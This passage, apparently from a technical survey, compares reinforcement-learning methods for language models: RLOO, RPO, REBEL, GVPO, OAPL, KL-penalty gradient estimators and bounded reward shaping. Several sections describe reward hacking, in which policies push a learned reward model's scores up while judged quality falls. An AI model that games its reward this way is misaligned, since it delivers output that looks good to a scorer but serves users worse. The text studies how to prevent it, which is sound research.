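| 8B, held-out chatbot prompts | 77.9 ± 0.5 | 78.6 ± 0.1 |
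| 8B, AlpacaEval prompts | 74.8 ± 1.1 | 77.9 ± 1.0 |
| 70B, held-out chatbot prompts | 78.5 | 85.7 |
| 70B, AlpacaEval prompts | 76.1 | 85.5 |

Sun and colleagues also plot one run of each method. Under RPO-bwd, the reward rose faster and the KL to the reference rose more slowly. They write that the RLOO run "exploded in the middle", and report that multiple RLOO runs crashed, while the reward rose steadily in every RPO-bwd run.

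The win rates do not reflect any loss of performance after a crash. Sun and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and reported the one with the highest validation reward, so a crashed run would be scored on its state before the crash. It would also have had fewer useful steps, so part of the seven-point gap at 70B may come from RLOO stopping early rather than learning more slowly.

The judge and the training reward are the same model, so these win rates measure how well each method raised the training reward. In a second set of runs, Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on the judge's preferences and optimised the policy against that instead. The 70B win rates on held-out chatbot prompts were then 52.6 percent for RLOO and 52.9 percent for RPO-bwd, hardly better than the starting model. The learned reward model's scores kept rising while the judge's scores fell. This is reward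 hacking, and the bounded coefficient did not prevent it.

### Other explanations for the crash

The published scores make it less likely that RLOO crashed because of enormous coefficients like those in the example with rewards of 10 and 100, at least for ordinary responses. Under RLOO, the 70B model's average score rose by 0.33 points, and its response beat the starting model's on 78.5 percent of prompts. If the score differences follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.4. Scores for different responses to the same prompt would then have a standard deviation of roughly 0.3, and most of RLOO's coefficients would already lie well inside the range from −1 to 1.

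RPO-bwd's coefficients were probably larger than RLOO's, because Sun and colleagues searched values of η between 10 and 30 for the 70B model. For four responses that score 5.8, 5.5, 5.5 and 5.2, with the policy still equal to the reference, RLOO's coefficients are 0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4. RPO-bwd's are 0.66, −0.20, −0.20 and −0.25 at η = 10. At η = 30 they are 0.75 for the best response and about −0.25 for each of the others, so the method raises the best response and lowers the other three almost equally. The two methods therefore differ in how they treat ordinary groups, as well as in whether the update is bounded.

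The bound could still have mattered in rarer cases. A garbled response with a very low score would give RLOO a large negative coefficient. Drift from the reference policy could also do this through the KL penalty. At β = 0.03, the largest value in the search for RLOO, a gap of 100 between two responses' log-ratios makes their KL penalties differ by 3 points, about ten times the typical spread in scores. The penalty's contribution to the coefficient grows as the policy moves away from the reference, so a run that was already drifting would receive increasingly erratic updates. Both explanations are guesses, since Sun and colleagues did not publish coefficients or gradient norms from the steps before a crash.

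Adam also limits the effect of outliers. At its default settings, a single enormous gradient moves a weight by at most about 3 times the learning rate in that step, and by about 30 times the learning rate in total as the momentum decays. Beyond a certain size, a larger outlier moves the weight no further. An outlier can still matter, because 30 times the learning rate is a lot of movement in the direction of one bad batch for a run of 250 steps.

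The learning rate could be a more ordinary explanation. At 70B, Sun and colleagues used the same rate for both methods. At 8B, they searched between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 8 × 10⁻⁷, and the gap between the methods on held-out chatbot prompts shrank to 0.7 points. RLOO may have needed smaller steps on the larger model. It beat DPO, which trained on a fixed set of responses, by 77.9 to 70.5 percent at 8B but lost to it by 78.5 to 81.7 percent at 70B, so something probably went wrong with RLOO at the larger size in particular.

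RPO-bwd's KL rose more slowly than RLOO's, so it moved the policy less per step even though both used the same learning rate. Smaller steps would normally slow the reward as well, but RPO-bwd's reward rose faster. However, noise in an update can push the policy away from the reference without raising the reward, so a lower learning rate might have improved both RLOO's KL and its reward.

A stricter KL penalty does not explain the slower drift. RPO-bwd's optimum depends on β/η, which lay between 0.0001 and 0.001 in the 70B search, while RLOO's equivalent lay between 0.001 and 0.03. Relative to the reward, RPO-bwd's penalty was never stronger than RLOO's. RPO-bwd did have an advantage in tuning because it had two settings to search. RLOO had only one, since changing η has the same effect as changing β under the squared distance.

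A decisive control would keep RLOO's formula and change one thing at a time. One set of 70B runs could lower the learning rate until RLOO's KL rose at the same pace as RPO-bwd's. Another could keep the original rate and shrink any group of coefficients whose absolute values add up to more than 2. If the lower learning rate prevented the crashes, step size would be enough to explain the result. If only the limit on the coefficients prevented them, the bound would explain it. If neither did, the next explanation to test would be the shape of the softmax coefficients. Each version would need several random seeds, because an unstable method sometimes completes a run.

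### Squared losses that start afresh with each batch

Other researchers have kept the squared distance and changed the reference. In RLOO, the log-ratio compares the policy with a frozen model, often with a small β, so the implicit rewards may stay far from the scores for the whole run. If the log-ratio instead compares the policy with the model that generated the current batch, taking several steps on that batch can bring the implicit rewards closer to the scores. The coefficient can start large but shrinks as the fit improves.

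Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, proposed this for pairs of responses y and y′. Let ℓ be the log-ratio of the policy to its version at the start of the current round. With the symbols used so far, their loss is

( β · [ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′)] − [r(y) − r(y′)] )²

At the first step both log-ratios are zero, so the gradient matches that of RLOO with two responses, up to a constant factor. Suppose the rewards are 10 and 0 and β = 1. The coefficient starts at 10, falls to 6 when the log-ratios differ by 4, and reaches zero when they differ by 10. If the difference overshoots to 12, the coefficient becomes −2 and the gradient step shrinks the difference. Without a KL penalty, RLOO's coefficient would stay at 10 for as long as it reused the pair.

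Gao and colleagues also prove a link to the natural policy gradient, an older method that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than its weights. If the optimiser solves an approximation of the loss that is linear in the weights, the resulting step is RLOO's gradient rescaled according to that measure. In practice they ran AdamW on the original loss, so the rescaling is only part of the motivation.

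Their results show that REBEL performs well but provide little evidence about stability. On the TL;DR summaries with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, REBEL won 78.1 percent of comparisons with human-written summaries, using two responses per prompt. RLOO won 77.9 percent using four, a figure that Gao and colleagues copied from Ahmadian and colleagues. No RLOO run crashed in this comparison. The same table lists PPO at 77.6 percent, a figure from a third group that is ten points higher than the one Ahmadian and colleagues obtained for PPO. Differences in tuning between groups can therefore affect win rates more than the choice among these algorithms.

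A more direct test of stability comes from Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *GVPO++*, an extension of their earlier *GVPO* (2025). Their update coefficient is

(r_k − r̄) − β · (ℓ_k − ℓ̄)

where r̄ and ℓ̄ are means over the group. Multiplied by K/(K−1), this is the squared-distance coefficient that Sun and colleagues identify with RLOO, except that the reference is now the policy from the start of the current batch. Each batch contains 1,024 prompts and provides four updates.

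When Zhang and colleagues removed the log-ratio term, leaving only r_k − r̄, training went well at first and then diverged after about 10 percent of the run. Accuracy was 73.0 percent on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 83.8 for the full method, and 7.2 percent on the harder AIME 2024 problems, compared with 20.7. The task was mathematics with checkable answers, and if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, r_k − r̄ always lies between −1 and 1. This run therefore diverged even with a bounded coefficient, while the full method stayed stable with an unbounded term added. The learning rate was ten times NVIDIA's, assuming the ablation used the rate from the main runs, and three of every four updates used slightly stale samples, so this divergence may have a different cause from NVIDIA's crashes.

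Zhang and colleagues also tried removing each half of the log-ratio term, which consists of −β · log π and +β · log π_old, each minus its group mean. With either half missing, the model produced incoherent text and scored zero on every benchmark. They take this as proof that both halves stabilise training. A simpler explanation is that each half is huge and the two nearly cancel. The log-probabilities of two long answers can easily differ by 100, which at the paper's β of 0.1 gives a difference of 10, while rewards differ by at most 1. With only the second half, the update mostly makes likely answers likelier, and with only the first, it mostly makes them less likely. Neither version tests how an otherwise sensible update behaves with less to stabilise it.

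Zhang and colleagues also prove that if the policy reaches the optimum in each of n rounds, training with the moving reference gives the same result as a single optimisation with a penalty of β/n against the original model. The penalty in each round holds the policy near its latest version but doesn't stop the total drift from growing. Their gains over GRPO were small in their most careful measurement, which used 10 random seeds on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy rose from 76.3 to 77.4 percent on MATH500 and from 13.6 to 15.6 percent on AIME 2024.

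Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, let the sampling policy μ fall much further behind. Their method, OAPL, minimises

Σ_i ( β₂ · log( π(y_i|x) / μ(y_i|x) ) − (r_i − V) )²

The baseline V = β₁ · log( (1/K) · Σ_i exp(r_i/β₁) ) estimates the value of the best policy that a KL penalty toward μ would allow. It lies between the group's mean reward and its highest reward. With β₁ = 1 and half of the answers correct, V is 0.62, while the mean reward is 0.5. Their derivation calls for a single β, but they used β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.001, so the proof that the loss leads to the exact optimum no longer applies.

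With β₂ = 0.001, the update in this example stops raising the probability of a correct answer once its log-probability has risen by 380. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, the average token's probability rises by about 4 percent before this happens. For an answer of 100 tokens, it would have to rise 45-fold, which is impossible for most tokens. At this setting, the shrinking coefficient can therefore restrain the policy on long reasoning tasks, but it would have almost no effect on short chat responses.

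On competition mathematics, Ritter and colleagues refreshed the sampling policy only every 50 updates, and training stayed stable when they extended the gap to 100. GRPO reached lower accuracy and its entropy collapsed, even though its samples were at most one update old and it corrected for the remaining mismatch. In a coding experiment, the gap grew to about 400 updates. The 14-billion-parameter model matched DeepCoder, a public model trained with a modified GRPO, with about 200,000 sampled responses to DeepCoder's 650,000.

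These runs had no RLOO control. In the mathematics runs, Ritter and colleagues also scaled down any gradient whose norm exceeded 0.001, a very low threshold that limits outliers regardless of the coefficient. GRPO had the same threshold, so this clipping cannot explain why OAPL did better, but it may help explain why neither method diverged. The coding runs used a much looser threshold of 1.0, so they are better evidence that the squared loss works with old samples.

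### Later uses of the bounded update

NVIDIA later used RPO in a released model. Bercovich, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-Nemotron*, trained their 49-billion-parameter model with two rounds of online RPO, each 500 steps long. Its score on the Arena-Hard chat benchmark rose from 69.1 to 88.1, and it improved on every other benchmark they used except one for following instructions. They probably used RPO-bwd, because they set η to 3 and a separate η would be redundant under the squared distance. With β at 0.00001, a reward gap of one point corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 300,000. The KL penalty was effectively absent, yet training remained stable for four times as many steps in total as the longest of the 2025 comparison runs. Bercovich and colleagues did not run RLOO for comparison.

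RLOO worked elsewhere in the same project. Fewer than 120 steps of RLOO training, using a program that checked whether responses followed detailed instructions, improved both the 49-billion-parameter model and a larger 253-billion-parameter one. Sun and colleagues mention that an earlier NVIDIA release, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, was also aligned with RLOO. So RLOO does not always crash at this scale, and the failures in the comparison depended on something more specific than model size.

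*REAL* (2026), which trains language models to grade text, bounds the coefficient more crudely. It divides RLOO's advantages by their standard deviation within the group, then clips them to the range from −1 to 1. For rewards of 10, 0, 0 and 0, division gives 1.73 for the good response and −0.58 for each of the others, and clipping reduces the 1.73 to 1. The four coefficients then sum to −0.73, because clipping weakens the push toward the good response but not the push away from the others. RPO-bwd avoids this imbalance because its coefficients always sum to zero. The paper presents the clipping as an aid to stability but does not test training without it.

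One direct comparison favours RLOO over a method with bounded advantages. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to give shorter answers by penalising length and needless self-checking. This training failed with GRPO, whose advantages cannot exceed 3.9 at 16 responses per prompt, the number used in the RLOO runs. Training with RLOO stayed stable. The RLOO runs used large batches of 128, which reduces noise, and the penalty itself may also have helped. GRPO may have failed because it inflates small reward differences, which here came from differences in length.

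## KL penalties that fail to hold the policy in place

Both methods in the NVIDIA comparison included a KL penalty, yet the KL to the reference rose under both, and faster under RLOO. A penalty can fail to stop this drift because β is too small or because the software computes the penalty's gradient incorrectly. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) reports the gradient error in several open-source projects and papers.

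### How small changes per token add up

A response's log-ratio L is a sum over its tokens:

L = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = Σ_t log( π(y_t|x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t) )

Suppose the tokens that the policy writes are typically about 10 percent more likely under the policy than under the reference, which is a log-ratio of 0.1 per token. Over 500 tokens, the log-ratios add up to 50, so the policy is about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely as the reference to write that exact response. The KL between whole responses is likewise the expected sum of the KLs at each token, so a logged KL of 0.1 per token and one of 50 per response can describe the same policy.

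RLOO subtracts β · L from the reward. At β = 0.05, a correct 500-token answer with a reward of 1 and L = 50 scores 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. A wrong 300-token answer with the same drift per token has L = 30 and scores 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, the same as the correct one. At β = 0.1 the wrong answer scores higher, with −3 against −4. At β = 0.001 the penalties are only 0.05 and 0.03, so the correct answer scores higher. A value of β that works for short chat replies can therefore favour short wrong answers on long reasoning tasks.

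There is a limit to the drift that a penalty allows, at least in theory. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses training with exact gradients and concludes that the penalty bounds how far the policy moves but not in which direction. The bound is easy to derive. Training starts at the reference, where the KL is zero, and exact gradient ascent never lowers the objective. Therefore

E_π[r] − β · KL ≥ E_ref[r]

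If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL cannot exceed 1/β, which is 20 at β = 0.05 but 1,000 at β = 0.001.

If the reference solves a problem 1 percent of the time, the nearest policy that always solves it is the reference restricted to its correct answers. The KL from that policy to the reference is log(1/0.01) = 4.6, regardless of answer length. A KL of several hundred on such a problem is therefore mostly drift that the reward did not require. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how the optimum π⋆ approaches a restricted policy of this kind as the KL coefficient β shrinks.

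Gradient noise can also move the policy away from the reference. Near the reference, the KL grows with the square of the distance the weights have moved, so a series of random steps raises it roughly in proportion to the number of steps, even if none of them improves the reward. The penalty's gradient is zero at the reference and grows with distance, so with a small β the policy can drift a long way before the penalty is strong enough to balance the noise.

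### Why differentiating the estimate goes wrong

The KL is Σ_y π(y|x) · L(y), and the policy appears in it twice, once as the sampling probability and once inside L. The product rule gives one term for each:

∇KL = E[ L · ∇log π ] + E[ ∇log π ]

The second term is zero because ∇L equals ∇log π when the reference is constant, and ∇log π averages to zero over responses sampled from the policy. Baselines add no bias for the same reason. A programmer who wants to minimise the KL may sample some responses, average their log-ratios and add the result to the loss. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it misses the first term and computes only ∇L. The logged value is then an accurate estimate of the KL, but its gradient is noise that averages to zero and does not keep the policy near the reference.

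Many libraries use a different estimator, which the researcher John Schulman proposed in a blog post:

k = π_ref/π − 1 − log( π_ref/π )

The ratio π_ref/π averages 1 over the policy's own samples, so k also has the KL as its average. It is never negative and usually varies less than the log-ratio. Its gradient is

∇k = ( 1 − π_ref/π ) · ∇log π

The 1 contributes nothing on average. The remaining term averages to −Σ_y π_ref · ∇log π, which is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π). This loss pulls the policy toward the reference, but it minimises a different divergence from the one in the objective, which is KL(π ‖ π_ref).

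Tang and Munos call this pull incidental. Multiplying the π_ref/π − 1 term by any number λ leaves the average of the estimate unchanged but multiplies the average gradient by λ. At λ = 0, the estimator becomes the plain log-ratio and the pull disappears. A third estimator, ½L², is a biased estimate of the KL, but its gradient, L · ∇log π, is correct on average.

### A two-outcome example

Suppose the policy chooses between outcomes A and B with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the reference is uniform, and a single logit z (the log-odds of A) controls the policy. Then ∇log π is 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B. The table shows the gradient each method computes when it samples A or B, and the average of the two, weighted by the probabilities of A and B.

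| Gradient with respect to z | Sample A | Sample B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, L · ∇log π | 0.059 | 1.448 | 0.198 |
| Log-ratio as a loss | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Low-variance estimator as a loss | 0.044 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

Gradient descent moves z in the direction opposite to the sign of these numbers, so a positive average brings the policy back toward the reference. The log-ratio loss pushes z down slightly nine times in ten and up sharply the tenth time, and these pushes cancel on average. The low-variance loss pulls the policy back toward the reference twice as strongly as it should.

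The error grows as the policy drifts from the reference. At probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the correct gradient and the gradient of the low-variance loss are both about 0.05. At 0.99 and 0.01, the correct gradient is 0.045, but the low-variance loss gives 0.49. Nearly all of the 0.49 comes from the one sample in a hundred that lands on B, whose gradient is 48.5. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, explains that tokens that have become much less likely under the policy than under the reference get very large, unbounded weights, and that the resulting noise accumulates and makes training unstable.

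The two penalties also lead to different final policies. If A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0 and β is 0.1, the intended objective is highest when A has a probability of 99.995 percent. With the opposite KL, the objective is highest at 95.2 percent. The same β can therefore restrict the policy much more under one penalty than under the other.

Tang and Munos ran simulations with 100 outcomes and four samples per update. In one test, they started the policy away from the reference and tried to minimise the KL alone. The log-ratio loss increased the KL because its random steps moved the policy further from the reference. The low-variance loss reduced the KL, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. When they added a reward, neither faulty loss moved the policy closer to π⋆.

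### What happened with language models

Tang and Munos then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 mathematics prompts, with a reward for matching the correct answer. They plotted the training reward against the KL to the reference, where a better method reaches the same reward at a lower KL. Stronger penalties improved this trade-off. The log-ratio loss had the worst trade-off whatever the value of β, as expected for a penalty with no average effect. The low-variance loss and the correct gradient had similar curves at β = 0.001, and Tang and Munos found the same pattern at other values of β.

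Tang and Munos suspect that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two KLs were almost equal, as they are in the example at 0.55 and 0.45. The penalty probably did not keep it there, since β = 0.001 is weak enough to allow a KL of 1,000. A longer run might have separated the curves. They report no collapse in these runs, so their results show that a faulty loss can weaken the penalty, but not that it destabilises training.

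To test a larger gap, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL between them, with no reward. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, while the low-variance loss made little progress. Computing the gradient for whole responses worked better still. A loss that sums separate terms for each token penalises each token only for its own divergence. But an early token can lead the response into a passage where the two models disagree strongly, and only a gradient for the whole response accounts for this.

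### The penalty in the reward and in the loss

RLOO avoids the faulty derivative because it subtracts the log-ratio from the reward, and the reward then multiplies ∇log π, which gives the correct first term of the product rule. GRPO instead differentiates the low-variance estimator in its loss. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested each estimator in both the reward and the loss. They used RLOO with five responses per prompt to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

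| Estimator | Place | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| Log-ratio | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| Low-variance | Reward | Correct minus opposite KL | Partial or full collapse at every β |
| Low-variance | Loss | Opposite KL, token by token | Stable, lower test scores |

The collapses with the low-variance estimator in the reward occur because the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference. In the two-outcome example, this estimator is 0.14 for A and 2.39 for B. The policy already chooses B too rarely, and the larger penalty on B makes it rarer still. The average gradient is −0.202, which has the wrong sign.

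The log-ratio loss subtracts β from every response's update coefficient, which has the same effect as raising every baseline by β. With rewards of 0 and 1, no RLOO advantage exceeds 1, so at β = 1 even a correct answer never gets an upward push. As with any baseline, the shift cancels on average only if the samples come from the current policy. This effect fits the Qwen model's instability at β = 1. It fits the Llama results less well, since those runs were unstable at β = 0.05, 0.3 and 1 but not at 0.1. Chance probably played some part, because a shift of 0.05 is small.

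Of the two stable versions, putting the log-ratio in the reward gave better results. At β = 0.05, it gave the Qwen model average relative gains over the other version of 6 percent on mathematics tests and 19 percent on science tests outside the training subject. For Llama, the gains were 16 and 4 percent, respectively. However, Shah and colleagues compared the versions at equal β, and the same β can restrain the policy more under the opposite KL. Since lower values of β gave higher scores in both versions, the other version may have scored lower partly because its penalty was stricter. A comparison at equal KL, like that of Tang and Munos, would show how much of the gap remains without this difference in strictness.

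Developers can also repair the low-variance estimator by placing it in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the product rule. In the example, −0.202 + 0.4 gives the correct 0.198. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes an equivalent fix for GRPO that multiplies each token's estimate by its importance ratio. That ratio is 1 on fresh samples, but its gradient is ∇log π, so automatic differentiation recovers the missing term. In 150-step runs by Shah and colleagues, every version with a correct gradient outperformed the low-variance loss.

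The choice of estimator matters even more if the low-variance formula uses whole responses instead of tokens. The formula then contains exp(−L), which is about 5 × 10²¹ when L is −50. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) avoids this exponential by using ½L² to train a diffusion language model, which fills in text in no fixed order. On Sudoku puzzles, the model learned with the squared estimator, but its reward stayed low with the low-variance one.

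Putting the KL penalty in the reward has a drawback too, because every token's update coefficient then includes the noise from the whole response's penalty, while in GRPO's loss each token has only its own penalty term.

### Defaults in training libraries

Hugging Face puts the KL penalty in the reward for RLOO and in the loss for GRPO. By default, its RLOO trainer sets β to 0.05 and limits responses to 256 tokens. For a response of that length, a KL divergence of 0.1 per token lowers the reward by 1.28 points. If the trainer takes several steps on one batch, it computes the penalty from the policy that generated the batch, so the penalty stays the same as the policy changes over those steps.

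*REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)*, from the manual for another training library, Swift, describes the same division between the two algorithms and a setting that moves the penalty from one place to the other. Shah and colleagues list the options that put the plain log-ratio in the reward in three more libraries, veRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, and add that a fourth, Prime-RL, seems to have removed its KL term. In veRL and SkyRL, the estimator and its placement are separate options, so users should check that they have not put the low-variance estimator in the reward.

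### Training without the penalty

*DAPO* (2025) gives the usual argument for dropping the KL penalty when training on checkable answers. Human-feedback training is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the original, but a model has to move far to learn to reason at length, so the penalty serves no purpose there. A program that checks answers is also harder to exploit than a reward model, and dropping the penalty frees the memory that the reference model would occupy.

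Several experiments support this view. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run without a KL penalty did best. *Kevin* (2025) reports that a model trained to write programs for graphics processors became unstable and produced repetitive nonsense. A KL penalty with β = 0.001 made the reward level off, while a tight limit on the gradient norm kept training stable without this effect. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics, though other subjects benefit from different strengths.

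*DAPO* shows that a reasoning model will drift, but not that all of its drift is useful. In the *APO* (2025) experiments, which trained models on images and text, runs without a KL penalty learned faster at first, but their performance later declined while the penalised runs kept improving. The unpenalised runs also did worse on general tests outside reasoning.

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao et al., 2025) argues that dropping the KL penalty suits raw pretrained models better than models that already reason well. In its experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained with GRPO. Without a penalty, the model's entropy fell sharply early in training and stayed low, while a penalty with β = 0.0001 slowed the fall. This effect is surprising because such a weak penalty would in theory allow a KL of 10,000. The experiment would be worth repeating with several random seeds.

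The penalty did not keep the longer runs stable on its own. In one, scores on a programming test dropped sharply, and in others the KL divergence jumped and progress stopped. Liu and colleagues then replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy being trained and reset the optimiser's state, after which training recovered. They made both changes at once, so either could have helped.

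Such resets should have the same effect as lowering β, according to the analysis in *GVPO++*. In experiments reported in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the two approaches reached similar reward model scores, but true quality was much higher with resets. The path training takes can therefore affect the resulting quality even when the theoretical optimum is the same.

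Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) report the clearest collapse without a KL penalty in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. Without a KL penalty, the reward rose at first and then collapsed within 800 steps, while the policy moved far from the reference. With a penalty of β = 0.001, the reward still fell to zero around step 900.

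Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty limits average drift but does not prevent large individual updates to the policy. β may simply have been too small, and they tested only one value in this setting. In a related experiment, they used an objective with neither an importance ratio nor a clip. Training collapsed within about 120 to 180 steps in both runs, but a sufficiently strong KL penalty stabilised it.

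How much a weak penalty helps also depends on the cause of the instability. Shah and colleagues trained a model on Countdown with samples that were up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a penalty with β = 0.005 stabilised it, using either the log-ratio in the reward or the low-variance estimator in the loss. The same β only delayed collapse in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), where the reward was the model's own confidence. That reward favours a degenerate policy, and a weak penalty does little to change the optimum.

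Some reported benefits of a KL penalty come from penalizing divergence from the sampling policy rather than the reference policy. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO's error rose during training when the penalty was absent and correct answers were rare. But those models started from random weights and had no reference policy, so the penalty measured the KL to the sampling policy. The result is evidence for limiting how far the policy moves on each batch, not for tying it to its starting point. The Countdown runs of Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this, since GRPO stayed stable without a KL penalty when it made two updates per batch, which allowed the clip to act.

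## Limiting the reward: bounded scores in human-feedback training

Developers can also limit the reward model's scores, which a KL penalty leaves unchanged, by passing each score through a function with a minimum and a maximum before computing advantages. Bounding the scores matters mainly in human-feedback training, because answer-checking programs usually return only 0 or 1. In experiments from 2025, bounded rewards often prevented or delayed collapse with small reward models but brought no clear benefit with a large one.

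### How one extreme score affects its group

The usual training loss for a reward model is −log σ(δ), where δ is the gap between the preferred response's score and the other's, and σ(δ) = 1/(1 + e^−δ) is the sigmoid function. Niu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Absolute to Relative* that the slope of this loss, σ(δ) − 1, is negative at every finite gap, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. They conclude that scores tend to grow without limit, but this holds only where the labels never contradict each other. If 80 percent of annotators prefer one response, the average loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Even then, the loss does not limit the score of unfamiliar text, which a policy can start to write as it drifts.

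An outlier distorts RLOO and GRPO in different ways. In the earlier group with rewards 3, 1, 0 and 0, suppose the reward model mistakenly scores the first response 30. Under RLOO, the second response's advantage is still 1.33 higher than those of the last two, but the update now mostly raises the probability of the first response and lowers the probabilities of the rest.

GRPO limits the first response's advantage to 1.73, but the second response's lead over the last two shrinks from 0.82 to 0.08. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that as a high outlier reward among K responses grows, the advantages of all the other responses approach the same value, −1/√(K−1). Training then no longer favors the better responses among them.

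### When a high score stops meaning high quality

An outlier score does little harm if the response is excellent. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this is likely, treating each score as true quality plus a random error. Suppose half of all responses are good (quality 1) and half are bad (quality 0). The table gives the probability that a response is good, given its score, for three error distributions, each with a scale of 1.

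| Error distribution | Score 2 | Score 5 | Score 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Cauchy (very heavy tails) | 71% | 60% | 53% |

A higher score is always better evidence of quality when errors are normally distributed, but when they are heavy-tailed, a very high score is more likely to come from a large error than from high quality, so it is almost no evidence of quality. Gui and colleagues also show that if errors vary most for poor responses, even normal errors can make the top-scoring response worse than a random one.

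In a test that picked the highest-scoring answer from sets of real candidates, tail failures were rare, and all of them occurred in code generation. However, the candidates came from frozen models. Reinforcement learning moves the policy toward whatever scores highest, so it can reach text that a frozen model would almost never write.

### A sigmoid centred on a reference response

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose two principles. The training reward should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

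r_train = σ( r − r_ref )

where r is the score of the policy's response and r_ref is the score of a response to the same prompt from the reference policy. Centring matters because the reward model's loss depends only on differences between scores, so a raw score has no natural zero. The result is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the policy's response to the reference one. Early in training r − r_ref is near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. Raising it from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the training reward, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004.

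To test the first principle, that rewards should be bounded, Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and capped the reward r at a fixed ceiling. Lower ceilings reduced the reward model's score but raised the win rate against the starting model, as judged by another language model. Raising the KL coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect. The KL result supports restraining optimization in general rather than bounding rewards, since a larger β leaves the reward unbounded.

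For the second principle, a comparison of several S-shaped functions found that centred versions had higher win rates than uncentred ones. A steeper sigmoid shifted three points to the right gave lower win rates early on, and reward hacking followed later.

After one epoch of PPO, the policy trained with PAR won 70.8 percent of length-controlled comparisons with the starting model on AlpacaEval, and the policy trained on raw scores won 0.1 percent. Two other bounded rewards were also tested. The policy trained on scores rescaled by their running minimum and maximum won 67.0 percent, and the one trained on scores clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean won none. If that mean is a running average, the clipping ceiling rises with the policy's scores. The min–max range can also move, and the win rate with min–max rescaling fell in a second epoch while PAR's held steady. PAR's scale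 stays fixed because its reference responses come from a frozen model.

PAR weakens the incentive to exploit the reward model but does not remove it. The preference probabilities tracked the judge's verdicts only up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points over the reference. The sigmoid still has 64 percent of its maximum slope there, so PAR keeps rewarding higher scores well into the unreliable range, though by less and less. Fu and colleagues also report that PAR does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. Its main benefit is keeping the win rate high for longer.

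### Which algorithms benefited

Fu and colleagues then tested PAR on four base models with PPO, GRPO and advantage actor–critic (A2C), and included DPO for comparison. They did not test RLOO or plain REINFORCE. A2C is closely related to both because it uses an unclipped policy gradient, but it has a critic.

When trained with A2C on raw scores, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model began reward hacking and then collapsed. Between about 15,000 and 17,000 steps, the reward model's score rose from 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell. Over the next 4,000 steps the score dropped to 1.7, and the win rate ended at 40 percent. With PAR, the win rate stayed near 74 percent. PPO runs on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also showed reward hacking on raw scores before collapsing, and PAR prevented both collapses. Reward hacking may therefore have led to the collapses,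 perhaps because the policy began producing text that the reward model scores erratically.

GRPO did not collapse with or without PAR. On the Llama model, PAR reduced a late decline, and the final win rate was about 62 percent, compared with 52 percent for raw scores. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, PAR did slightly worse than raw scores, at 81 percent compared with 84 percent. Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR helps mainly by stabilising the critic, which predicts very large rewards poorly, and GRPO has no critic.

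GRPO's normalisation is another possible explanation. In a group of two, responses that score 5 and 6 points above the reference get rewards of 0.993 and 0.998 under PAR. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns these into advantages of −1 and 1, the same as the raw scores would give. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it would keep the difference at 0.004.

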